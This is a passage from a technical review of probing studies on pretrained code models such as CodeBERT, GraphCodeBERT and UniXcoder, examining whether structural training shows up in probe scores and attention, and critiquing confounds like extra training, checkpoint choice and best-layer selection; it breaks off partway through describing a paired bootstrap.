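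Counting can still be hard for a linear probe. Suppose one coordinate of the token vectors is 1 for every `if` and 0 for every other token. Averaging the vectors of a function with *n* tokens and *k* if statements gives *k*/*n* in that coordinate, which is the proportion of `if`s. For `f` this is 1/21, and a function with 42 tokens and two if statements gets the same value. To recover *k*, the probe would have to multiply by *n*, which a linear probe cannot do. A low score may mean that the model's layers have not computed the total, even though the token vectors contain the information needed to compute it.

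### Fifteen tasks in 2023

*INSPECT* extended the method to 15 tasks, eight code models and BERT. Karmakar and Robbes again used balanced sets of 10,000 Java methods and a linear probe, this time with one summary vector per method. They trained the probe on 60% of each set, validated it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%, about 2,000 methods. They report the best layer for each model and task.

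The results for GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERT on three of the counting and complexity tasks appear below, together with the complexity result from 2021:

| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity, 2021 | 41.4 | 46.7 | +5.3 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, 2023 | 39.5 | 36.8 | −2.7 |
| Path complexity, 2023 | 32.3 | 35.4 | +3.1 |
| Number of unique variables, 2023 | 31.1 | 33.7 | +2.6 |

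The reversal on cyclomatic complexity is the most informative result in the table. The same researchers tested the same property in the same language, again with a linear probe, but the difference between the two models changed by 8 points. The 2021 lead was too large for the choice of test methods alone to explain. Its disappearance suggests that details such as how the researchers chose the methods or summarised each one affect the probe results more than the differences between the two models do.

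The 2023 differences are also close to what chance could produce. With 2,000 test methods and accuracies between 30% and 40%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.5 points if their errors are independent, so each of these gaps is about two standard errors. Picking the best of a dozen layers for each model adds some more random variation.

The lead on unique variables fits GraphCodeBERT's training. The function `f` has three variables and nine occurrences of them, and GraphCodeBERT was trained to connect such occurrences. The opposite results on the two complexity tasks look more like noise. Data-flow training might conceivably help more with the arrangement of branches than with their number, which would favour path complexity, but the number of decisions strongly affects both measures, so a real advantage on one would normally bring at least a small advantage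 on the other.

GraphCodeBERT does better than CodeBERT on six of the 15 tasks and worse on nine. If the two were equally good and the tasks independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time. In the body of the paper, Karmakar and Robbes call the two models essentially tied.

Their abstract, however, reports that models with some structural information, such as GraphCodeBERT, represent the characteristics of code better. The comparison with CodeBERT doesn't support this. CodeBERT is the natural baseline because GraphCodeBERT builds on it, and outperforming BERT or a less closely related code model would not show that the data-flow graph was responsible.

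### Why UniXcoder did badly

UniXcoder scored above CodeBERT on only one of the 15 tasks, and below BERT on six. If UniXcoder and CodeBERT were evenly matched, UniXcoder would score higher on at most one of 15 independent tasks about once in 2,000 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be luck. UniXcoder's pretraining included flattened syntax trees, which should, if anything, have improved its scores on tasks about code structure.

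UniXcoder received no syntax tree in the probe, but this probably explains little of the result, because Guo and colleagues had prepared the model for plain code and used plain code in all their own tests after pretraining.

The "unimodal" checkpoint that Karmakar and Robbes probed may never have been pretrained on syntax trees. Microsoft's *unixcoder-base-unimodal* page has an empty description, so it can't be used to check. If the checkpoint wasn't trained on trees, its low scores aren't evidence against training on them.

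The wrong checkpoint doesn't explain the low scores, though, because the alternative did worse on every task. If that alternative was the finished model, UniXcoder's probe scores fell on every task during the stage that added trees. Comparing the two checkpoints is closer to a fair test of the trees than any comparison with CodeBERT, since both belong to the same model. But that stage also added comments, the contrastive task and comment generation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trees.

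### The choice of summary vector

The contrastive task could have caused such a fall by changing where UniXcoder stores information about a whole function. The task trains only the average of the final token vectors, so it doesn't require any single vector, such as the start marker's, to summarise the function. The start marker's vector is a common summary for BERT and similar models, but a probe that reads it from every model would put the finished UniXcoder at a disadvantage.

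If the unimodal checkpoint predates the contrastive task, this explanation works only for the finished model, because the average of the checkpoint's vectors would have had no special training either. The two explanations for UniXcoder's weakness therefore partly exclude each other, since the probed checkpoint had either seen trees and been trained to use the average, or done neither.

A mismatch in the input could affect both checkpoints. Microsoft's *Model Card for UniXcoder-base* provides separate code that adds UniXcoder's mode token and returns a vector for the function, and its code-search example selects encoder mode. In decoder mode, the start marker can attend only to itself, so its vector would be identical for every function. Omitting the mode token but allowing attention in both directions would be a much milder error, though the network would still receive an input unlike those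 it was trained on.

The model card also has an example that shows how different a good function vector can be from a good structural one. It uses two functions that are identical except that one tests `a>b` and returns the larger argument, while the other tests `a<b` and returns the smaller. Their cosine similarities to the phrase "return maximum value" are 0.30 and 0.19, respectively. Swapping the sign leaves the structure unchanged, as it did in `f`, so every structural probe should produce the same result for both functions. UniXcoder's vectors for them differ in a way that helps with search but is irrelevant to those probes.

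One example proves little, but a larger test by Guo and colleagues points the same way. They took functions in Ruby, Python and Java that solved programming problems, and used each one to search for others that solved the same problem. The models had no further training for this. The score is mean average precision, which is 100 if all the right functions come first:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 4.94 |
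| GraphCodeBERT | 9.17 |
| UniXcoder without the contrastive task | 13.73 |
| UniXcoder | 20.45 |

UniXcoder is well ahead, and the contrastive task accounts for a large part of its score. So its function vectors are fairly good overall. Many functions have the same number of if statements, so that number helps only a little with the contrastive task.

### Competing training tasks

The summary vector cannot fully explain UniXcoder's weak results, because UniXcoder also did worse than CodeBERT in Anand and colleagues' token-level tests and Ma and colleagues' syntax tests, neither of which depends on one vector for a whole function. UniXcoder's mix of training tasks, which Ma and colleagues also suspected, is the most plausible common cause of these results.

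UniXcoder was trained considerably less than CodeBERT on encoding code with attention in both directions. Guo and colleagues alternated between objectives at each step. Before they added syntax trees, there were three objectives, and only masked language modelling trained the encoder mode that CodeBERT also uses. A third of the 200,000 steps on code is about 67,000 steps, or roughly 68 million examples at 1,024 per step, compared with up to 205 million for CodeBERT. This doesn't mean UniXcoder learned only a third as much, because its inputs could be longer and the other two objectives trained the same weights.

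The other objectives may also have trained the same weights for different uses. In left-to-right prediction, the layers had to give each token a final vector that helps predict the next token, while in masked language modelling they had to give each hidden position a vector that recovers the missing token. None of the studies tests this effect directly, which would require training UniXcoder only in encoder mode, once with the trees and once without.

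### What fine-tuning changes

All these probes use models as they were after pretraining, but developers usually fine-tune such models before using them. Shi and colleagues measured what this does to the representations. They fine-tuned UniXcoder and GraphCodeBERT to find Python functions that match a description, then ran four probes on the weights from before and after:

| Probe | Random representations | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
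|---|---|---|---|
| Type of each token | 76.14 | 99.98 | 99.95 |
| Matching code with its syntax tree | 64.70 | 95.60 | 95.10 |
| Finding programs that do the same thing | 46.10 | 73.25 | 71.55 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 34.80 | 89.80 | 62.20 |

(The third row gives mean average precision and the others accuracy, all averaged over three runs.)

The first three scores barely change after fine-tuning, but the score on cyclomatic complexity drops by 27.6 points, losing half of what pretraining had added over random representations. Shi and colleagues write in their abstract that fine-tuning preserves most code properties. This is true of three of the four, but the exception is complexity, which they chose to represent structure.

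The table doesn't name its model, but the 89.80 and 62.20 almost certainly belong to UniXcoder, because Shi and colleagues write that the paper presents UniXcoder's results and leaves GraphCodeBERT's to an online appendix. They add that their findings generally hold for GraphCodeBERT too.

Nor do the scores come from any one layer. The probe reads a weighted mix of all the layers,

*F* = Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *λ<sub>l</sub>* *H<sub>l</sub>*,

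where *H<sub>l</sub>* contains the vectors from layer *l* and training adjusts the weights *λ<sub>l</sub>* together with the probe. For complexity, the last layer received the largest weight both before and after fine-tuning.

Shi and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changed each layer, which helps to explain the drop. They computed the similarity between every pair of 5,000 code snippets at each layer, before and after fine-tuning, and correlated the two sets of similarities. In the bottom nine layers, the correlation stayed above 0.8 for all five tasks. In the top layer, it was 0.5 or lower for every task except code completion. Fine-tuning therefore mostly changed the layers that contributed most to predicting complexity. The probe was free to put more weight on the lower layers but apparently gained little from doing so, which suggests that a linear probe cannot easily get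 the total number of branches from those layers.

Shi and colleagues think results on complexity suffered because searching for code by description doesn't require information about complexity. They also considered vanishing gradients, where training signals fail to reach the lower layers, but dismissed this because the network's shortcut connections prevent it. Their first explanation is plausible and fits UniXcoder's strong results in code search and weak results on structural probes.

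The pretrained score of 89.80 is on a different scale from the scores in *INSPECT*, so it doesn't necessarily contradict UniXcoder's poor results there, where CodeBERT scored only 39.5% on the same property and UniXcoder beat it on just one task. Guessing would score 10% on the ten balanced classes of the 2021 study, while random representations reach 34.80% in the test by Shi and colleagues. Their test probably had fewer or less balanced classes, and it used Python and all the layers at once. It shows that a probe can get far more about complexity from pretrained UniXcoder than from random representations, but Shi and colleagues did not probe CodeBERT, so their test can't show whether UniXcoder encodes complexity better.

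Anand and colleagues, in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, also report that fine-tuning weakens the encoding of structure, but in their tests the losses include syntax and data flow. Shi and colleagues found that their syntax score fell by only half a point, but their probe's task is easier because many of the wrong trees will differ from the right one in obvious ways such as size. A model could lose a good deal of detail about which tokens belong together and still score well.

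Which information survives probably depends on the task. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) tested how well UniXcoder and four other code models detect security flaws in C and C++ functions. They compared the models with a classifier given only 23 numbers for each function, including its cyclomatic complexity, its number of local variables and the height of its syntax tree. The classifier reached an F1 of 20.3 out of 100, and UniXcoder, the best of the five models, reached 20.7.

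Weissberg and colleagues then found that the models can reproduce these numbers. They also found that changing the code to alter one of the numbers tends to shift the best models' predictions by a proportional amount. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it bears on what the models use as well as what their vectors contain. Complexity helps predict whether a function is vulnerable, so training to detect vulnerabilities favors keeping information about it, whereas training for code search does not. Weissberg and colleagues still consider the result disappointing, because they think models that do no better than a count of loops and variables are relying on superficial features of the code.

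## Do attention weights follow code structure more closely?

Attention weights set how much each token's vector takes from every other token, so they are evidence of where a model gets its information. GraphCodeBERT's pretraining restricted attention according to the data-flow graph, which might have led its heads to follow program structure even on plain code. The results are mixed. The single head that best matches the syntax tree belongs to CodeBERT, the text-only model, but GraphCodeBERT does better when researchers build whole trees from attention or measure how much attention overlaps with closeness in the tree.

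### Strong links between tokens with the same parent

In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan and colleagues fitted their distance probe and also compared attention with the syntax tree. They count two tokens as related if they share a parent in the tree but are not adjacent in the text, so a head cannot score well simply by attending to the next token. On line 4 of the running example `f`, which reads `x = b`, the `x` and the `b` are related. The `x` and the equals sign also share a parent but are adjacent, so they do not count.

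For each of the 144 heads in each model, Wan and colleagues took all the weights above 0.3 and calculated the share that joined related tokens:

*p* = Σ 1[*α<sub>ij</sub>* > 0.3] *r<sub>ij</sub>* / Σ 1[*α<sub>ij</sub>* > 0.3].

Here *α<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight from token *i* to token *j*, and *r<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the two tokens are related and 0 otherwise. The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all pairs of tokens in 5,000 snippets. The weights from one token add up to 1, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3. A head can therefore score well on a few strong links while missing most of the tree.

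CodeBERT's best head, in layer 11, scored 67.25%, and GraphCodeBERT's best, in layer 12, scored 59%. Both are probably far above chance, since only about 6% of the pairs of non-neighbouring tokens in `f` (12 of 190) share a parent. The weights of CodeBERT's best head also vary with the content of the code, so they don't depend on position alone.

CodeBERT's 8-point lead is less certain. It comes from comparing one head from each model, and a head needed only 100 strong links to qualify. If both heads had about 100, the difference would have a standard error of about 7 points.

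The measure also penalises attention that follows data flow. If the returned `x` in `f` attended strongly to the `x` on line 4, the head's score would fall, because the two tokens have different parents. The same is true of six of the eight data-flow edges in `f`. GraphCodeBERT's attention could therefore follow data flow more closely even though its score is lower, but Wan and colleagues did not test this.

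### Building trees from attention

Wan and colleagues also built syntax trees from the models without training a probe. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, they measured how differently the two tokens distribute their attention. One of their measures is the Hellinger distance,

*H*(*P*, *Q*) = (1/√2) √(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (√*p<sub>k</sub>* − √*q<sub>k</sub>*)²),

where *p<sub>k</sub>* and *q<sub>k</sub>* are the weights that the two tokens give to token *k*. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. The procedure then splits the code at the largest distance and repeats this within each part, as AST-Probe does with its predicted heights.

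The simplest serious competitor is a tree that always branches right, which means that every split separates the first token from everything after it. Code tends to have trees that lean this way, so Wan and colleagues also tried adding a right-branching bias to the models' distances. With *m* gaps between tokens, the bias turns the distance *d<sub>i</sub>* at gap *i* into

*d̂<sub>i</sub>* = *d<sub>i</sub>* + mean(***d***) × (1 − (*i* − 1)/(*m* − 1)),

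which favours early splits. (The formula printed in the paper divides by zero at the first gap, so this is presumably what they meant.) These are the F1 scores for Python, out of 100:

| Source of the tree | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 16.93 | |
| CodeBERT's token vectors, before any layer | 19.13 | |
| Always branching right | 26.36 | |
| CodeBERT | 45.37 | 50.18 |
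| GraphCodeBERT | 51.34 | 54.80 |

GraphCodeBERT leads by 6.0 points without the bias and 4.6 with it, but each score comes from the best setting for that model. With 12 layers, 12 heads or their average, and two ways of comparing attention, there were up to 312 settings to choose from. The paper does not mention choosing the best setting on separate data.

The choice matters most in the comparison without the bias. CodeBERT's best tree came from the average of all heads in layer 8, while GraphCodeBERT's came from a single head in that layer. Neither model led consistently. GraphCodeBERT scored 95.96% on parameter lists and CodeBERT only 40.99%, but CodeBERT led on arguments by 88.42% to 67.76%.

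With the bias added, both models did best with the same setting, the average of the heads in layer 9 compared by Hellinger distance. With that setting, GraphCodeBERT was ahead on all six constructs that Wan and colleagues report. This comparison is fairer, and it is the best evidence in their study that GraphCodeBERT's attention follows syntax more closely.

Hernández López and colleagues, who developed AST-Probe, object that the F1 score compares two different kinds of tree. A node in a syntax tree can have any number of children, while every inner node of an induced tree has exactly two. A binary tree for the 21 tokens of `f` has 20 inner nodes, but the simplified syntax tree has nine. Even if the induced tree contained all nine, its precision would be 45% and its F1 only 62. A score of 54.80 may therefore be closer to the maximum than it looks.

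Their other objection is that the score is partly random. Wan and colleagues represent each inner node by two of its leaves and pick one of these at random when there is a choice, so a correct node may fail to match. Both problems make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they affect the comparison between the models less, because the same ceiling and the same kind of noise apply to each model.

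Attention produced better trees than the models' hidden vectors. Hernández López and colleagues suggest this is because the distances between vectors used all 768 dimensions, many of which encode things other than syntax. Their probe worked best with 64 to 128 dimensions. The result therefore shows only that syntactic information is easier to extract from attention without training, not that attention contains more of it.

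### Overlap between attention and tree distance

In *CAT-probing*, Chen, Sun and colleagues use a score that also falls when attention is low between tokens that are close in the tree. They first keep only the token types that tend to attract attention in each language. For Python, these include identifiers, `def`, `return` and several brackets. The Java list has keywords, string literals and punctuation but no identifiers.

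For each remaining pair of tokens, *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the attention weight and *D<sub>ij</sub>* the number of steps between them in an extended syntax tree. The CAT-score is

Σ 1[*A<sub>ij</sub>* > *θ<sub>A</sub>* and *D<sub>ij</sub>* < *θ<sub>D</sub>*] / Σ 1[*A<sub>ij</sub>* > *θ<sub>A</sub>* or *D<sub>ij</sub>* < *θ<sub>D</sub>*],

where *θ<sub>A</sub>* and *θ<sub>D</sub>* are thresholds for strong attention and short distance. Suppose that 10 pairs have strong attention, 20 pairs are close, and six pairs are both. Then 24 pairs satisfy at least one condition, and the score is 6/24, or 0.25.

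GraphCodeBERT scored higher than CodeBERT, which scored higher than RoBERTa, on almost every layer and language. Chen and colleagues also tested UniXcoder, the only one of their four models trained on syntax trees, but did not include it in this ranking.

The extended tree includes data-flow edges, which may give GraphCodeBERT an advantage. The returned `x` in `f` is far from the `x` on line 4 in the ordinary syntax tree but only one step away in the extended one, and GraphCodeBERT was trained on exactly such pairs. This can hardly be the whole explanation, though, since GraphCodeBERT was also ahead of CodeBERT in Java, where the filter removes the variables.

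The extended tree also links neighbouring tokens. The `a` at the end of line 2 and the `if` on line 3 are four steps apart in the syntax tree but only one in the extended tree. A high CAT-score may therefore partly reflect attention to nearby text. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they set some of the method's parameters by hand.

The scores fall in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a few special tokens drawing attention away. Wan and colleagues found their best heads in the last two layers. Both results can hold, because one head in a layer can follow syntax closely even if the layer's attention as a whole does not.

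*What does Transformer learn about source code?* (2022) also avoids relying on one threshold. It keeps the strongest links in CodeBERT's attention that connect all the tokens without forming a loop, then measures how far apart the linked tokens are in the syntax tree. The findings were similar for GraphCodeBERT. *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (2022) instead tests whether the related token is among the *k* tokens with the highest weights. Its two code models, CuBERT and CodeBERT, are both text-only, so it cannot show whether added structure helps.

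All these methods use only the attention weights. Token *i* receives a vector from token *j* multiplied by the weight, so the size of the contribution depends on both. A weight of 0.4 on a vector of length 1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 10. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, found that accounting for vector size captured syntax in CodeBERT better than the weights alone did, in both Java and Python. Comparing only the weights could therefore miss a real difference between CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, or exaggerate a small one.

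### Attention to data-flow nodes

The GraphCodeBERT paper has an attention result of its own. On code-search test sets, Guo and colleagues measured how the start marker, whose vector serves as a summary of the input, divides its attention between code tokens and data-flow nodes. These are the percentages for three of the six languages:

| | Ruby | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes as a share of tokens and nodes | 9.9 | 5.4 | 19.4 |
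| Share of attention going to nodes | 17.7 | 10.3 | 32.3 |

In all three languages, the average node gets about twice as much attention as the average code token. Guo and colleagues conclude that data flow is important to how the model understands code.

That may be true, but the comparison between nodes and tokens is uneven, because every node is a variable, while the code tokens include brackets, commas and keywords. A start marker that attended more to variable names than to punctuation would produce the same pattern, even if it made no use of the edges. Comparing the nodes with the variable tokens they came from would have been more informative.

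The result is also weak evidence about how GraphCodeBERT represents plain code. The start marker can attend to nodes only if the input contains them, and the probing studies appear to have supplied only text. Without nodes, this attention has to go elsewhere. It might go to the variables in the code or to the separators, and the percentages don't show which. CodeBERT has no nodes, so it has no corresponding figure.

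### Links between keywords and identifiers

Anand and colleagues, in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, argue that the usual threshold of 0.3 gives a misleading picture because it discards more than 99.5% of attention weights. These are the percentages that remain above 0.3 and above the threshold of 0.05 that they prefer:

| Threshold | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
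| Above 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Above 0.05 | 1.62 | 1.12 | 0.84 |

At a threshold of 0.3, they found high precision but very low recall. Most of the remaining links joined related tokens but covered only a small part of the tree. They chose 0.05 because it gave most heads the best balance between precision and recall, then compared the best-balanced head in each layer.

Anand and colleagues also object that the heads with the highest precision mostly attend to the next token, which they say is always related to the current one unless a line break separates them. That is an overstatement, since the neighbouring tokens `if` and `b` in `if b > a` have different parents. The objection also applies less clearly to Wan and colleagues, who did not count neighbouring tokens as related.

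With the lower threshold, attention covered at most about 40% of syntactic relations and 55% of data-flow relations in any model, including GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder. These two models have fewer links above 0.05 than CodeBERT, which makes high recall harder to reach unless a larger share of those links is correct.

To find out which syntactic relations are missing, Anand and colleagues separate identifiers, such as `x` and `b`, from syntactic tokens, such as keywords, operators and brackets. In line 3 of `f`, the `if` and the colon are syntactic tokens with the same parent. In `x = b`, the two names are related to each other and to the equals sign.

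They compare each head's links with two versions of the syntax graph. One contains all the relations between tokens with the same parent, and the other keeps only those between syntactic tokens. For each version, they count the links they would have to add or remove to turn the head's graph into the syntax graph, and divide by the number of tokens. The full version required 1.5 to 2 times as many changes. They conclude that attention captures relations among syntactic tokens and among identifiers, but not between the two groups.

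The conclusion is stronger than this comparison supports. Adding a relation to the target graph lowers the number of changes by one if the head already has that link, because the link no longer has to be removed, and raises it by one if the head lacks the link. An increase therefore means that the head lacks more than half of the added relations, but it may still have many of them.

GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder show the same gap in their attention as the text-only models. This is not very surprising for GraphCodeBERT, because data-flow edges connect variables to each other and never to keywords. It is more disappointing for UniXcoder, because its training contained the missing relations explicitly. Its flattened trees placed identifiers and keywords inside the same pairs of opening and closing symbols.

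The hidden vectors have a similar weakness. In the tree-distance test, accuracy drops when the token paired with a keyword has to be an identifier and cannot be just any token. The drops, in percentage points, are:

| Layer | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 11.6 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 13.4 |

The differences between CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are small enough to be due to chance, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. UniXcoder's drops are clearly larger than CodeBERT's. The structure-trained models therefore have the same problem as CodeBERT.

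Anand and colleagues also plotted the distances between CodeBERT's vectors in two dimensions. The `def` of a function lay near its brackets and colon, while identifiers lay far from syntactic tokens, including the equals signs that connect them. They present this as evidence against earlier probing studies. However, a trained probe could still find structure along particular directions in the vectors, which neither these distances nor the raw distances that Ma and colleagues reported can rule out.

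### Attention in larger models

Anand and colleagues report that models with billions of parameters encode significantly less about code than smaller ones. The contrast is strong in attention, where CodeGen, with 3.7 billion parameters, has hardly any links in its deeper layers that match the syntax or data-flow graphs. This may be partly due to its design. CodeGen reads from left to right, so an earlier token can never attend to a later one. If the comparison counts links in both directions, CodeGen can have at most half of them.

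The evidence from hidden vectors is weaker. These are the average accuracies in percent at each model's last layer:

| Test | GraphCodeBERT | CodeGen |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, keyword to any token | 70.6 | 56.8 |
| Distance, keyword to identifier | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| Same parent, keyword and any token | 81.5 | 80.5 |
| Same parent, keyword and identifier | 80.5 | 80.0 |

CodeGen is far behind on only one of the four tests. On the distance test, it does better with identifiers than with tokens in general, whereas the smaller models do worse with identifiers.

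Anand and colleagues argue that a model cannot work out which branch will run when its `if` does not attend to the variables in the condition. They suggest this may be a fundamental limitation of transformers, the type of attention-based network used in all these models. But information can also reach the `if` indirectly. In `if b > a`, the `b` can pass information to the `>` in one layer, and the `>` can pass it to the `if` in the next, without any strong link between `if` and `b`.

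CodeRL is a counterexample in their own results. It is a version of CodeT5 trained with feedback from test cases, and it writes much better code than CodeT5, but its attention covers no more of the relations in the code.

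## What else differs between the models being compared?

All the comparisons so far used models that their developers had already trained and released. Such models differ in much more than the structure they received, so a gap between their probe scores has several possible causes:

gap = effect of structure + effect of extra training + effect of other objectives + effect of data + chance.

A probe measures only the combined effect of the five differences between the models, so its results can't show how much each difference contributed. Running more probes on the same checkpoints doesn't solve this, because those checkpoints still differ in all five ways at once.

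### GraphCodeBERT's second round of training

To save time, Guo and colleagues started GraphCodeBERT from CodeBERT's released weights. They then trained it on 200,000 batches of 1,024 sequences, a total of 204.8 million sequences, or about 89 passes over their 2.3 million functions. CodeBERT's own training on code used up to the same number of sequences, so GraphCodeBERT's weights have had about twice as much training on code as CodeBERT's.

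In AST-Probe's Python test, GraphCodeBERT's lead over CodeBERT was only about a twentieth of CodeBERT's lead over RoBERTa, although each lead followed training on the same number of sequences. Further masked language modelling, with diminishing returns, could produce a gain that small without any graph.

The extra training also affects how to interpret the cases where GraphCodeBERT does not lead. If more training on code does not lower probe scores, then GraphCodeBERT's small leads on syntax are an upper limit on what the data-flow graph added. But UniXcoder's probe scores seem to have fallen during its last stage of training, so a loss from something else could be hiding a benefit from GraphCodeBERT's graph.

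The mix of programming languages changed too. CodeBERT trained on functions with and without documentation, and a large share of those without it were in JavaScript. Guo and colleagues describe only documented functions, and they drew each batch from a single language *i* with probability

*q<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>0.7</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*<sup>0.7</sup>,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the language's share of the functions. The exponent gives small languages more weight. The table applies this formula to the counts that Feng and colleagues published for CodeBERT's data, and assumes that CodeBERT drew its functions in proportion to their numbers:

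| | Go | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of CodeBERT's functions | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Share of GraphCodeBERT's further training | 16% | 21% | 9% |
| GraphCodeBERT's lead in AST-Probe (F1) | 0.0084 | 0.0032 | 0.0010 |

GraphCodeBERT's lead is largest in the language whose share grew most and smallest in the one whose share fell. Three languages would line up this way by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence. Still, the change in shares is a possible explanation that doesn't involve data flow.

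The reported dataset sizes also differ slightly. Feng and colleagues excluded the validation and test parts of CodeSearchNet and were left with 2.1 million documented functions, whereas Guo and colleagues give 2.3 million and say they used the same dataset. Guo and colleagues may just be quoting the size of the whole collection. But if they trained on all of it, a probe that uses CodeSearchNet's held-out functions would test GraphCodeBERT on code it had already seen.

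### What GraphCodeBERT inherited

GraphCodeBERT's training added edge prediction and node alignment but dropped replaced token detection, CodeBERT's task of spotting swapped tokens. Differences between the two models could therefore come from the dropped objective as well as the two added ones.

A model that starts from another model's weights can inherit the effects of an objective it never trained on. One task in *INSPECT* swaps two neighbouring tokens in half of the methods, turning `int foo = 4;` into `int = foo 4;`, and the probe must identify which methods were altered. Karmakar and Robbes report an accuracy of 71.2% for CodeBERT and 69.4% for GraphCodeBERT. The other seven models scored at most 54.8%, where guessing would score 50%. They suggest that replaced token detection works as a code-specific objective, because the model has to distinguish real code from code that is slightly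 wrong. That would explain CodeBERT's score, and GraphCodeBERT could have inherited the ability through its starting weights.

RoBERTa's weights are another possible source, since both models descend from them and *INSPECT* did not test RoBERTa. Either way, one of the largest differences between these two models and all the others probably comes from their shared ancestry. It would therefore be a mistake to compare GraphCodeBERT with CodeT5 or JavaBERT and attribute the difference to the graph.

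Feng and colleagues measured how much starting weights can matter. They trained CodeBERT with masked language modelling alone, once from random weights and once from RoBERTa's, then fine-tuned both versions to find the function that matches a description among 1,000 candidates. Their score, mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the right function always comes first:

| Version of CodeBERT | Score |
|---|---|
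| Masked language modelling, random start | 0.6998 |
| Masked language modelling, RoBERTa start | 0.7549 |
| Both objectives, RoBERTa start | 0.7603 |

Changing the starting weights added 0.0551, about ten times as much as adding replaced token detection. The result comes from code search after fine-tuning, so the ratio may not hold for probes. But it is a good reason to be suspicious of any comparison in which the starting weights differ.

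### How UniXcoder differs from CodeBERT

UniXcoder shares CodeBERT's number of layers and vector length, and not much else. Most of the entries in its column come from the appendix of the UniXcoder paper by Guo and colleagues:

| | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | RoBERTa | CodeBERT | None named |
| Sequences in its own pretraining | Up to 204.8 million, code and comments | 204.8 million, code and comments | 512 million of web text, then 307.2 million of code |
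| Longest input | 512 tokens | 512 tokens and 128 nodes | 1,024 tokens |
| Objectives | Masked language modelling, replaced token detection | Masked language modelling, edge prediction, node alignment | Masked language modelling, left-to-right prediction, denoising, contrastive task, comment generation |
| Attention between code tokens | Both directions | Both directions | Three patterns |
| Vector for a whole function | Start marker | Start marker | Average of all tokens |

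UniXcoder's starting weights are unclear. The paper doesn't mention any, but the model card for a related checkpoint, Microsoft's *unixcoder base nine*, lists RoBERTa as the "parent model". This may refer only to the architecture. UniXcoder has a new vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces, fitted to programming languages, so its developers would have had to convert RoBERTa's table of token vectors to reuse it.

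The vocabulary itself affects probing. A tokenizer fitted to code may keep a name whole where RoBERTa's would split it into three pieces. Studies that probe whole tokens usually average the vectors of the pieces, so the number of vectors averaged for the same name can differ between models. This can also change the baseline computed from the token vectors before the first layer.

Web text made up 62.5% of UniXcoder's 819.2 million training sequences. The flattened trees appeared only in the last 102.4 million, and training removed the tree symbols from half of those. The trees are therefore a fairly small part of the difference between UniXcoder and CodeBERT. It would be unjustified to attribute UniXcoder's low scores to them, just as it would be to attribute GraphCodeBERT's leads to the data-flow graph.

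Karmakar and Robbes acknowledge that their models vary in several ways, so they can't unambiguously identify what causes the differences in results. They nevertheless conclude that the training objective is one of the most important factors, partly because models with code-specific objectives tended to do better. Their evidence mostly fits that conclusion, but UniXcoder, which had code-specific objectives, did worse than BERT on six tasks. CodeBERT also counts as having such an objective only if replaced token detection qualifies.

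### One checkpoint per model

Even if two models were trained identically except for the use of structure, they would still differ by chance. Pretraining depends on the order of the data, which tokens are masked, and sometimes random starting weights, so a different random seed gives a different checkpoint and a slightly different probe score.

The size of this variation is unknown for these models. Troshin and Chirkova used one checkpoint per model because developers usually release only one. They averaged their results over several splits of the data, which shows how much the probe's score varies with the split but not how much it would vary if the model were pretrained again.

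Suppose repeated runs of the same recipe gave F1 scores with a standard deviation σ of 0.003. The difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.003, or about 0.0042. GraphCodeBERT's lead in Python is 0.0032, and single runs of two equally good recipes would differ by at least that much about 45% of the time. If σ were 0.0005, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. The published leads of 0.001 to 0.008 could therefore be noise or real differences, depending on σ, which none of the probing studies estimates.

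GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERT are not independent, because GraphCodeBERT was made by training CodeBERT further. GraphCodeBERT partly inherited the effects of chance in CodeBERT's training run, and the inherited part cancels when the two models are compared. The effects of chance in GraphCodeBERT's further training remain in the comparison.

### Choosing the best layer

Many of the studies report each model's score at its best layer, which makes every score a little too high. If all 12 layers were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the highest score would be 1.63 standard deviations above the true value on average. With a standard deviation of 0.002, the excess would be 0.0033, about as large as GraphCodeBERT's lead in Python. Errors in neighbouring layers are probably similar, so the real excess should be smaller.

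Much of this inflation cancels when both models have 12 layers, but some may remain because a model with several layers near its peak has more chances of a lucky score than a model with one clear peak. Models with six layers, such as CodeBERTa, also have fewer chances. For six equally good layers, the inflation is 1.27 standard deviations.

Troshin and Chirkova avoided the problem by choosing the layer on separate data. Hernández López and colleagues report the layer with the best F1 and don't mention choosing it on separate functions, though they had a validation set they could have used for this. In Python and JavaScript, they compare CodeBERT's layer 5 with GraphCodeBERT's layer 4. In Go, where the lead is largest, both models peak at layer 5.

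### What a paired bootstrap can establish

A paired bootstrap would show whether a lead of 0.0032 could come from the particular functions in the test set. AST-Probe's test set has 4,000 functions in each language. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score both models on every function and record the difference *d<sub>i</sub>* for function *i*.
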